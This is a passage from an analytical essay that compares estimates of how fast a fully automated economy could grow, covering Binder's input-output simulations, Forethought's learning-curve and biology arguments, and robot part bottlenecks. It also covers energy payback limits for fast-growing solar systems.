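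A lag slows growth more when the supplier also needs a lot of capital. If making the part takes $15 of capital per dollar of sales, a three-year lag lowers the growth rate from 0.55 to 0.45.

All these rates assume that someone ordered the plants in time. To keep up with growth of 0.571 a year, the part's makers must start building today for demand in three years, which will be 5.5 times today's. This happens automatically in the model because it assumes the economy has been growing steadily for years and will continue to do so. A real manufacturer would have to trust a forecast. If every supplier waited until its own customers ran short, the price increases that prompt new plants would come three years too late.

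If growth instead begins today and nobody has ordered ahead, the part's makers can supply only $1 of parts a year for the next three years, so machine makers can produce only $100 of machines a year. In steady growth, machine output would have risen 5.5-fold in that time. Even if the part's makers ran their existing plants around the clock and got 40% more from them, machine output would reach only $140 a year.

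The loss depends on what owners do while they wait. Suppose they order enough new plants for the part on the first day and keep building other machines, which stand idle until the parts arrive. After three years, production jumps to about 2.7 times its starting level, and the economy is about 1.3 years behind one that had ordered ahead. If owners see no reason to buy machines they can't yet use, output is still at its starting level after three years, and the economy has lost the full three years. Binder's simulation of the path from today's economy also assumes a planner who knows what to order, and lags delay the first doubling considerably there too.

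## Expanding from today's factories

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only once every industry is the right size, and American industries today are far from those sizes. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how long they would take to get there if no industry can produce more than its existing plants allow. Of the three main estimates, this is the only one in which a supplier can limit its customers' output simply because it is still too small.

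### Making machines before power stations

Suppose power companies own $950 of equipment and machine makers own $50. Each dollar of equipment at a machine maker produces a dollar of new equipment a year, which either industry can use, and nothing wears out. If the machine makers sell everything to the power companies, electricity output takes 19 years to double.

If machine makers install the new machines in their own factories first, their output doubles about every eight months. After 2.9 years they make $950 of equipment a year, and in one more year they can equip the power companies a second time. The doubling then takes 3.9 years in total, the shortest time possible. The next doubling requires $1,900 of equipment but takes only 1.7 years because the machine industry is already large.

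Before his main simulation, Binder does a simpler calculation for investors who build a separate automated economy inside the present one. They put a share s of GDP into it every year, and it reinvests everything it makes, so its own growth rate is g. Its output matches that of the existing economy after

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g·k/s)

years, where k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. If g is 0.6 and k is 3, investing 13% of GDP gives 4.5 years and investing 0.1% gives 12.5. Binder reports about five years and about twelve. The investors' share matters much less than the growth rate, because most of the new economy's capital comes from its own output.

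The formula assumes that the investors can buy machinery, steel and building work in the right proportions from the first day. At 13% of GDP, their spending would equal everything the United States now spends on new structures, equipment and housing.

### A planner with limited plants

The main simulation covers 71 industries, because solving the 398-industry version takes too long. An imaginary planner starts with today's capital and decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. If x is the list of outputs and q the list of capacities, the planner has to respect two limits:

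x ≤ q

B(dq/dt) ≤ x − Ax − Dq − c

The matrices A, B and D are the same as in the steady-growth calculation. The second line means that new capital can't require more of any product than is left over.

The planner may leave plants idle or let them wear out. Household consumption, c, stays at today's level so that living standards don't fall. Net exports also stay the same, so American plants have to supply all the extra production.

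The planner tries to end a fixed period with the largest possible economy in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Binder argues that a different goal would barely change the path, because of the turnpike theorems. Suppose the planner wanted as many shoes as possible in ten years, and that an economy full of shoe factories grows at 0.4 a year while the fastest mix grows at 0.7. Each year in the fastest mix would leave the economy 35% larger than a year in the shoe-factory mix. Moving into the fastest mix, and back to shoes at the end, takes about the same amount of time however long the period is. So over a long enough period, the best plan for shoes and the best plan for electricity look alike except near the end.

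This doesn't hold for short periods. In the power company example, expanding the machine makers first is worthwhile only if more than a year remains.

### How long each doubling takes

Binder measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, mostly electricity, because every industry needs energy. Utilities are also the slowest to expand among the industries that matter for growth.

| | Free labour, present hours | Robots and computing at central costs, present hours | Same costs, emergency use |
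|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate with 71 industries | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Years until utilities produce twice as much | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times as much | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times as much | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals double within months because today's output is much smaller than fast growth requires. Utilities take longer because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves fewer resources to divert to them, and because power stations need a lot of capital.

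At emergency use, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1, close to the one year it would take at a steady growth rate of 0.71 a year. Starting with the wrong mix of industries therefore works like a one-off delay. Three doublings at the steady rate would take 2.9 years, so today's mix adds about two years. At present hours, it adds nearly four.

Longer hours help so much because they raise the output of existing machine makers before anyone builds a new plant. But the 2.4-year figure depends on running plants day and night from the beginning, when there are hardly any robots to cover the night shifts. In his August essay, Binder suggested that idle factories would restart and that many people might take factory jobs during the boom, which could fill some of the gap.

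### Construction delays and saving

Binder then adds a construction lag that is the same for every industry and assumes that no plants are under construction at the start. He also limits the share of output that owners can save, as long as consumption doesn't fall below today's level. The table shows how many years utilities take to produce two and four times as much as today, at emergency use.

| Largest share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
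|---|---|---|---|
| High enough not to slow growth | 2.4 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / over 10 |

A one-year lag delays the first doubling by more than three years because expansion happens in rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before. For example, builders put up a plant that makes machine tools, the tools go into a turbine factory, and the turbines go into a power station. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic and concludes that the first doubling would probably take four to five years.

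If consumption stays fixed, the share of output saved passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doesn't expect people to accept that, but finds that limiting saving to about 70% makes almost no difference, because above that level the machinery and construction industries are already expanding as fast as they can. If saving is limited to 20%, close to the 18% of GDP that now goes to private investment in the United States, the first doubling takes almost six years without any lag.

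He also let consumption grow at a fixed rate. Consumption could not start growing at once, because several industries sell their entire surplus to households and have no spare capacity. When its growth began after a year, the first doubling took about 3.2 years in the case he highlights.

Households might consume less in a real boom than in the simulation, which guarantees them today's consumption. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods at first. Consumers would then buy less, leaving more resources for growth.

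Binder mentions two other simplifications, which work in opposite directions. Investors would need time to start redirecting capital, and the first automated construction projects would probably be slow. But by the time AI can do all work, the economy may already have shifted somewhat towards automation and capital goods.

### Converting existing factories

Forethought expects existing capital to speed up the first doublings in the number of robots. Owners would switch factories to making robots, and by the time they had to build new factories, better robot technology would have made them cheaper to build.

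The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests a broader version of this idea. The planner can demolish any of the roughly $50 trillion of existing capital and reuse its components, such as building work, machinery and electronics, in another industry. This loses some of the value, because a shop is poorly suited to being a factory and a machine may be useful only for parts. Even when Binder assumed that an unrealistically large share survived, utilities reached each level at most a few months earlier.

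He says this is because most existing capital makes things that households still need, and much of the rest is housing, which can't be used to build factories. Letting households put off buying durable goods made a negligible difference, because these goods are less than 2% of consumption.

The two claims are about different products, so they conflict less than they seem to. Forethought counts robots, and people have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid ones, so a small part of the car industry could multiply that number. Binder measures electricity, and doubling it takes a second set of power stations, which nobody can make from shops and car plants.

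Binder's basic simulation also includes some of the flexibility that Forethought has in mind, since a machine maker can sell its whole output to robot factories instead of its usual customers without converting anything. Owners gain the few months by also taking plants apart.

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, uses weight to estimate how many robots car plants could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each, for a total of 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity could be converted to making 80-kilogram robots, the plants could produce about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching it might take less than five years. If manufacturers instead had to build the industry up from 10,000 robots a year, output would have to double every year for 17 years to reach a billion, roughly as fast as Tesla's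 car production grew in its fastest years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the build-up two to ten times faster than in the past.

On these figures, 1% of the world's car capacity could make more than eight million robots a year. But weight is a poor guide to whether a car plant can make a robot's joints. Todd also warns that another input, perhaps a particular type of sensor, could become the bottleneck.

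### The parts of a humanoid robot

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), written for Epoch AI, lists the parts in a fairly simple humanoid robot. For each part, it divides annual world production by the number each robot needs. The result is the most humanoids that manufacturers could build in a year if no one else bought that part.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present output could supply |
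|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Each robot in this design needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, which is enough for 500,000 robots. That is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids that manufacturers made in 2025. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison.

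More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Each hand of Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the units that move its joints. If the industry copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. The small reducers in fingers also differ from those in other joints, so current suppliers might not be able to make enough. However, warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and better software has sometimes let simple grippers do precise work.

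Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold rise in output by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and a rise of 10 to 30 times plausible if demand for robots surged. At six reducers per robot, 10 to 30 times present output would supply 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

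Factories are the other constraint. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months, so conversion saves a lot of time in the West but hardly any in China. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run the factories.

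Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly manufacturers have responded to sudden demand. US production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to robots, this implies that output of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones could double every 10 to 16 months. A commenter on a forum copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed that an effort like wartime aircraft production could raise humanoid production about tenfold a year at first.

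Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million likely only if things went unusually well. These figures assume that manufacturers are already making about 200,000 a year when demand surges. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports a forecast of slower growth. If world output grew by 94% a year from its 2025 level, it would be under 100,000 a year at the end of 2027. However, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree alone has committed to capacity for 75,000 humanoids a year.

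### Comparing the robot numbers

At emergency use, Binder's simulation has about 20 million robots in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. He cites Epoch AI's study as a check and calls the two paths broadly comparable. If production rose smoothly from 200,000 robots a year to between 5 and 15 million over three years, then doubled in the fourth, manufacturers would have made roughly 12 to 32 million robots by the end of the fourth year, a range that includes Binder's figure.

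The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots. They also assume money is no constraint and no other product is in such demand. In Binder's simulation, AI and robots do all the work, but every other industry is also trying to expand. His robots cost $30,000 each and can take any form, so some would need far fewer reducers than a humanoid.

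Denain and Rivière estimate the doubling time of 10 to 16 months for robot types that manufacturers already make in large numbers, not for humanoids. Their estimate is close to the one-year doubling time of the robots in Binder's model during steady growth, but that rate comes from the machinery, metals and power in the whole economy.

A stock of 20 million robots that doubles every year grows by about 14 million a year. If Binder's robots were humanoids of this simple design, that growth would take 84 million planetary reducers a year, which is 28 times what the world makes now and close to the top of the range that Denain and Rivière think possible by 2030. Todd's figure of a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times present reducer output, or 11 doublings.

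### What the planner takes for granted

The planner knows from the first day which industries will be short of capacity years later. In the example with power companies, it puts every new machine into machine factories for almost three years, while electricity output doesn't rise. Private owners would probably divide new machines between machine factories and power companies. If they split them equally, electricity output would take six years to double instead of 3.9.

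A surge in demand also coordinates suppliers and customers. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, makers of humanoid parts see too little demand to pay for dedicated production lines, but without those lines, robots stay expensive and demand stays low. A very large surge would probably break this circle, though smaller suppliers might still hesitate, since one that expands too soon bears the loss alone.

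Permits appear in the simulation only if they lengthen the lag. If owners apply years ahead for every plant they will need, a one-year wait postpones only the first plants. If they apply only once they have the money and materials, the wait works like a longer lag, which Binder estimates would add about three years to the first doubling. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but argues that factories would move to more permissive states and countries. Moving might help robot makers, but a power station has to connect to its customers.

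Some suppliers also depend on knowledge that few people have. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will limit how fast AI chip manufacturing can expand over the next decade. Binder assumes that AI can do any work people do, which removes that limit. But AI would first have to learn how to run the plants, and much of that knowledge is not written down. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a practitioner in the industry guesses, based largely on experience in existing plants, that AI as capable as people would raise growth in output of advanced chips only from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Output would then double about every four years.

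Finally, the simulation can't show shortages inside an industry. It has fewer than a fifth as many categories as the steady-growth calculation, so it groups makers of precision reducers with other machinery makers, and that whole group doubles within months. Even if reducers are the scarce part, the simulated robot factories never run out of them, because the simulation counts any machine shop's capacity as reducer capacity.

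Chips raise the same problem. Binder, replying to comments as djbinder, wrote that his results for the transition made him doubt that chips would be the bottleneck, but that he had not looked into it in detail. He thought this gap would be easy to fix and put it on his to-do list.

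## Growth rates claimed for future technology

Most of the growth rates so far are based on production methods that factories use now or have used before. Forethought and Binder also consider better technology, and their growth rates for it are much higher. Forethought thinks robots could eventually double in days or weeks. Its podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, discusses a case for weekly doublings. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a solar power system designed for fast growth could double in about two weeks. He gives no such figure for the whole economy. In his August essay, he wrote only that technology would start to improve within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones.

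### Learning curves

Forethought argues that if robots and other equipment become twice as easy to make, the same effort makes twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. It then estimates how much production has to grow before the cost of making these machines halves, a relationship economists call a learning curve or experience curve.

Forethought has no trustworthy curve showing how the cost of robots falls as production grows. The investment firm ARK Invest reports that costs halve with each doubling of production, but it does not publish its raw data. Forethought therefore uses curves from other industries, mostly from studies by Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020). To halve costs, production had to double 1 to 2.5 times in hardware, 2 to 5 times in a mostly electrical group, 1 to 10 times in chemicals, and 2 to 10 times in energy and farming. For the whole economy,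 the figure is three doublings. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Bloom and colleagues measured cumulative research spending, not units produced. Using their figures for robots assumes that total robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does, which Forethought considers roughly reasonable. Readers of Forethought's note argued about the curve for computer chips, where the table gives 0.2 doublings. One thought the real number was about two, based on an AI system's answer. Another expected that in every industry, superintelligent AI would need far fewer doublings than human engineers do, which would make curves based on human history too slow.

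A more basic problem is that much of the past fall in industrial costs came from using fewer workers. In a fully automated economy labour is already cheap, and growth depends on how much capital it takes to make more capital. Binder's comparison of old and new production methods suggests that this capital requirement rose while costs were falling. He calculates that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. AI engineers would have good reason to economise on machinery rather than labour, and they might do it quickly, but past learning curves are little help in predicting how quickly.

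### From 100,000 robots to 100 trillion

The appendix to Forethought's note addresses the objection that robots might fill the Earth before their technology became good enough for their numbers to double in days. It estimates how many robots the planet could support, and uses the learning curve to estimate how short the doubling time would be when they reached that number.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and a human body runs on about 100 watts. Five percent of that sunlight could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as people. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so production could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings.

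The appendix then assumes that production has to rise by one to five factors of ten to shorten the doubling time by one factor of ten. This is consistent with the one to five doublings in the main text, because the ratio is the same for factors of two and factors of ten. For example, if costs halve whenever cumulative production N doubles three times, cost is proportional to N^(−1/3), so multiplying N by 1,000 divides the cost by ten.

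The calculations below start with a doubling time of one year. The row for ten doublings is not one of Forethought's three cases, although Forethought's table of industries includes curves that slow.

| Doublings of production needed to halve costs | Doubling time after a billionfold increase | Years to get there | Doubling time after a 560-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 | 16 hours |
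| 3 | 9 hours | 5 | 44 days |
| 5 | 6 days | 8 | 103 days |
| 10 | 46 days | 13 | 194 days |

Forethought's three answers, "a few days", "a few hours" and "less than a second", match the second column apart from rounding. The longest is about 16 million times the shortest. The fastest case takes 0.03 seconds, in which light travels less than the diameter of the Earth, so it shows only that the curve cannot continue that far.

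The calculation depends most on the count of 100,000 robots, which places the whole industrial system at the start of its learning curve, as if it were a new product. But the one-year starting point comes mainly from the value and output of existing factories, and robots are only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The rest comes from construction, machinery, metals and other industries that have already produced a great deal and have far fewer doublings ahead.

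The fourth column instead measures the room for growth by energy use. Binder puts present world power at 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts), and Forethought's robots would use 10,000 terawatts, about 560 times as much. If the doubling time halves with every three doublings, it is about six weeks at the limit instead of nine hours. Doubling in days requires either a very steep curve or a type of machine for which industry is starting from nothing.

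The limit may also be too high. Binder estimates that his solar design would generate about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the world's land, well short of what the robots alone would need. Materials would also be a difficulty, since 100 trillion robots at 80 kilograms each would weigh 8 trillion tons, about 30 times the iron in known resources. Forethought expects energy, not raw materials, to set the limit, because carbon, oxygen and nitrogen can make a capable machine, as they do in the human body. That may be right in the long run, but no factory today makes robots from those elements alone.

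### Capital that gets cheaper slowly

Forethought cautions that the calculation applies one learning curve to robots and leaves out factories, other machines and infrastructure. A type of capital with a less favourable curve could hold back growth if nothing with a better curve can replace it.

A small share of slowly improving capital is enough to hold back growth. Suppose that 95% of capital, by cost, halves in cost each time the economy doubles, while the other 5% halves in cost every five doublings. The economy needs both in fixed proportions and starts with a doubling time of one year. After ten doublings, the fast-improving capital costs about a thousandth of what it did and the slow-improving capital a quarter. Together they cost 1.3% of the original amount, and the slow-improving capital accounts for 93% of that. The doubling time is then about five days, compared with nine hours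 if all capital had improved at the faster rate.

Capital that never gets cheaper limits how short the doubling time can become. If the doubling time starts at one year and this capital makes up 1% of the initial cost, the doubling time can't fall below 3.65 days. Buildings and other structures are about half of the capital in Binder's main calculation, so if robots learned to make everything else more cheaply, a one-year doubling time would never fall below six months.

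A reader who follows manufacturing made a similar point in a comment on the podcast's page, writing that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains, not repeated improvement of the design. This is one person's impression, but a curve fitted to a single product does leave out tooling and supply chains.

### Bacteria, flies and rats

Forethought's other argument for very fast doubling comes from biology. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines, so Forethought looks at animals with brains, which can act on what they sense. Fruit fly populations can double in days in the best conditions. Rats are a more cautious comparison, because flies are weak and have very limited minds. Rat populations take about six weeks to double.

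Forethought describes days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could double. A reader objected that it should be a lower bound, because evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator and a superintelligent designer might do better. The objection is sound in one respect, since an animal that doubles in two days shows that something like it can double that fast, but not that nothing can double faster.

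The comparison is weaker evidence about machines that must make every other machine, because a fly makes only more flies and starts with food in which other organisms have already assembled the sugars, fats and proteins it needs. A thousand flies that doubled every two days would number a trillion after two months and would need a billion times as much food. The two-day figure leaves out the time needed to grow that food, much as Feynman's five-week estimate for his miniature machine shop leaves out the electronics and steel the shop needs from outside.

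Forethought recognises part of this difficulty. Its replicators would have to be complex enough to make the machines that make all the machines in the modern economy. It suggests they might have instincts for when to stop copying themselves and start building, or might take instructions from AI. These suggestions address control, but they don't explain how something that grows like an animal, at moderate temperatures and from dissolved molecules, would produce steel or computer chips, which today require furnaces and clean rooms.

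One reader of Forethought's note proposed avoiding worldwide supply chains by using small organisms like fruit flies, which would multiply quickly, then merge and change form, as a caterpillar does, into large biological robots. The robots would then build ordinary mines and factories, which would make computers and industrial robots. This is the best case for treating the flies as relevant, because it separates the fast-copying stage from the manufacturing stage. But the manufacturing stage would still need the ordinary suppliers, unless biology could also produce the computing hardware, a possibility the reader mentions. Nobody has built an organism of this kind, so the proposal supports a claim about what physics may allow more than an estimate of growth.

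Plants and algae are a closer parallel to an economy because they gather their own energy. Binder notes that the fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours. But they cannot generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances, so he does not think anything like them could power a real economy.

### The energy ceiling

In Part 4, Binder works from physics instead of biology. He looks for the fastest-growing energy system that known physical methods would allow after decades of engineering progress. The system's energy payback time, the time it takes to generate the energy used to build it, limits its growth just as payback times limit the growth of single industries. A system with a payback time of ten days can't double in less than about seven days, even if nothing else requires energy.

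Present solar power systems take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. That time could be shortened by using less energy to make each kilogram of material or by using fewer kilograms. The first approach would save little energy for common metals, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed those ratios. Binder therefore concentrates on making everything thin and light.

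His panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil, and steel staples hold it to the ground. Its two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick, are made of crystals called perovskites. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre and has to last one year instead of the usual 25. Making a square metre takes 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site, that square metre delivers an average of 40 watts and recovers this energy in 28 hours.

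A usable system also needs cables, converters, power lines and storage. Binder chooses iron–air batteries for storage, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and rust it as they discharge. They lose almost half the energy, but iron ore is nearly free. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time is 10.4 days. Almost two-thirds of the energy used to build the system goes into the electrical equipment, mainly the line and its towers. At 3,000 kilometres the payback time rises to 28 days.

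Some of this technology is unproven. Manufacturers do not yet make perovskite panels of this type on a commercial scale. The battery's catalyst needs to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder developed the design with help from Claude and warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. But he thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many different materials.

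### The energy in the factories

The payback time so far covers only the power system, but building the factories that make it also takes energy. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, embodies 2.6 trillion joules, and the aluminium it makes in a year embodies about 62 trillion. The cell therefore has to run for about 16 days before its output embodies as much energy as the cell does.

Over a working life of many years those 16 days hardly matter. In an economy that grows at a rate g, however, the average age of capital is only 1/g. At a growth rate of 0.1 a day, the average smelter is ten days old and has not yet made enough aluminium to match its own energy. Faster growth therefore makes each unit of output carry more of the factory's energy. Binder adds this up over 36 processes and gets

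1/g = 10.4 + 154g

with time in days. The 10.4 is the payback time without factories, and the 154 combines the energy used in each process with the running time its plant needs to match its own embodied energy. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Without the factories it would be about a week.

Binder then accounts for lags by multiplying energy committed τ days early by e^(gτ). He assumes at this point that all the factories stand side by side, so the only lags are the time to process materials and the time to build plants.

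| Design | Payback time of the power system (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and lags (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power line, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| No power line, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

These are the shortest doubling times the energy system would permit, not forecasts. A system without storage produces nothing at night, so its factories stand idle for much of the day. The calculation accounts for the larger plants this requires.

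The weakest inputs are the sizes and building times of the plants, which Claude estimated. Most plants take two to three weeks to build in these estimates, and the hottest take up to five because their linings have to warm up slowly. But in Part 1, Binder expected robot crews to need three to six months for most structures. The doubling time is not very sensitive to building times, though. If every plant took six months, and builders committed its energy evenly over that time, the 16-day doubling time in the last row would become about 33 days. Binder also tried replacing his light plants with the capital that today's factories use, which raised the doubling time before lags from 13 days to 32.

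### Delay at each supply link

Binder also includes a fixed delay at every link of the supply chain for the time materials spend in transit, in storage and waiting to be loaded. Each unit of energy passes through two or three links between the mine and the finished power system, so a delay of four days per link adds roughly eight to twelve days to the total lag. Processing takes only a day or two for most materials, so even short delays between factories can take longer than the processing itself.

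Even with delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the four designs take between ten days and a month to double. Binder expects AI to cut most of these delays to less than a day by placing factories close together, although some raw materials would have to travel further. The slowest single steps, refining copper and nickel, take about a week each but hardly affect the doubling time, because the parts that need these metals account for only about 4% of the system's energy.

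Materials would limit how long such growth could last. Perovskites need iodine and caesium, and by about 100 terawatts, five or six times present world power, the panels would need more of each than today's reserves contain. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. He compares the requirements with total reserves but not with mining rates, which would be a tighter limit at a doubling every two weeks. Land would run out soon afterwards. Panels on all the world's land could generate 6,000 terawatts, and growing to that from 18 terawatts would take between eight and nine doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each.

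### Industries outside the calculation

Binder's result applies only to the energy system. He estimates the energy entries in the input-output model and sets all the others to zero, which gives an upper bound on the true growth rate. The rest of the economy could lower the rate a great deal. In his tables of present production methods, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Doubling in weeks would therefore require new designs for machine tools, steel mills and much else, as well as for solar panels.

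Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose longer supply chains are harder to analyse. None of the four parts of the series makes an equivalent calculation for these products.

Energy is also a poor measure of how hard such products are to make. The power system needs silicon devices to convert its electricity. They account for only 0.12 of the 10.4 days of payback time, and the plants that make them are included in the formula by the energy needed to build them. A chip plant's most specialised equipment probably takes little energy to make relative to its price, so a shortage of it would barely change the calculated payback time.

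Lags would also matter more for these products. An advanced chip now takes about 90 days to make, according to Part 3. If all the energy needed to make a product had to be used 90 days before the product was ready, a payback time of 10.4 days would mean a doubling time of 38 days instead of seven. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow 49-fold while one batch of chips was being made.

Advanced nanotechnology, which Forethought places at the end of an industrial explosion, could speed up growth. Its very small machines could build almost any structure physics allows, and small things are quicker to build. Binder leaves it out of his main calculation, but argues that a nanotechnological economy would still take weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country, because its batteries and conductors would be subject to the same physical limits. If it could do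 everything locally, the remaining limit would be the thickness of its solar panels, and he cannot rule out energy production doubling in several days. Some of Forethought's readers think superintelligent AI would go straight to this stage. One suspects that it would need only one laboratory and a few days, which would make most estimates of robot doubling times irrelevant, but offers no calculation.
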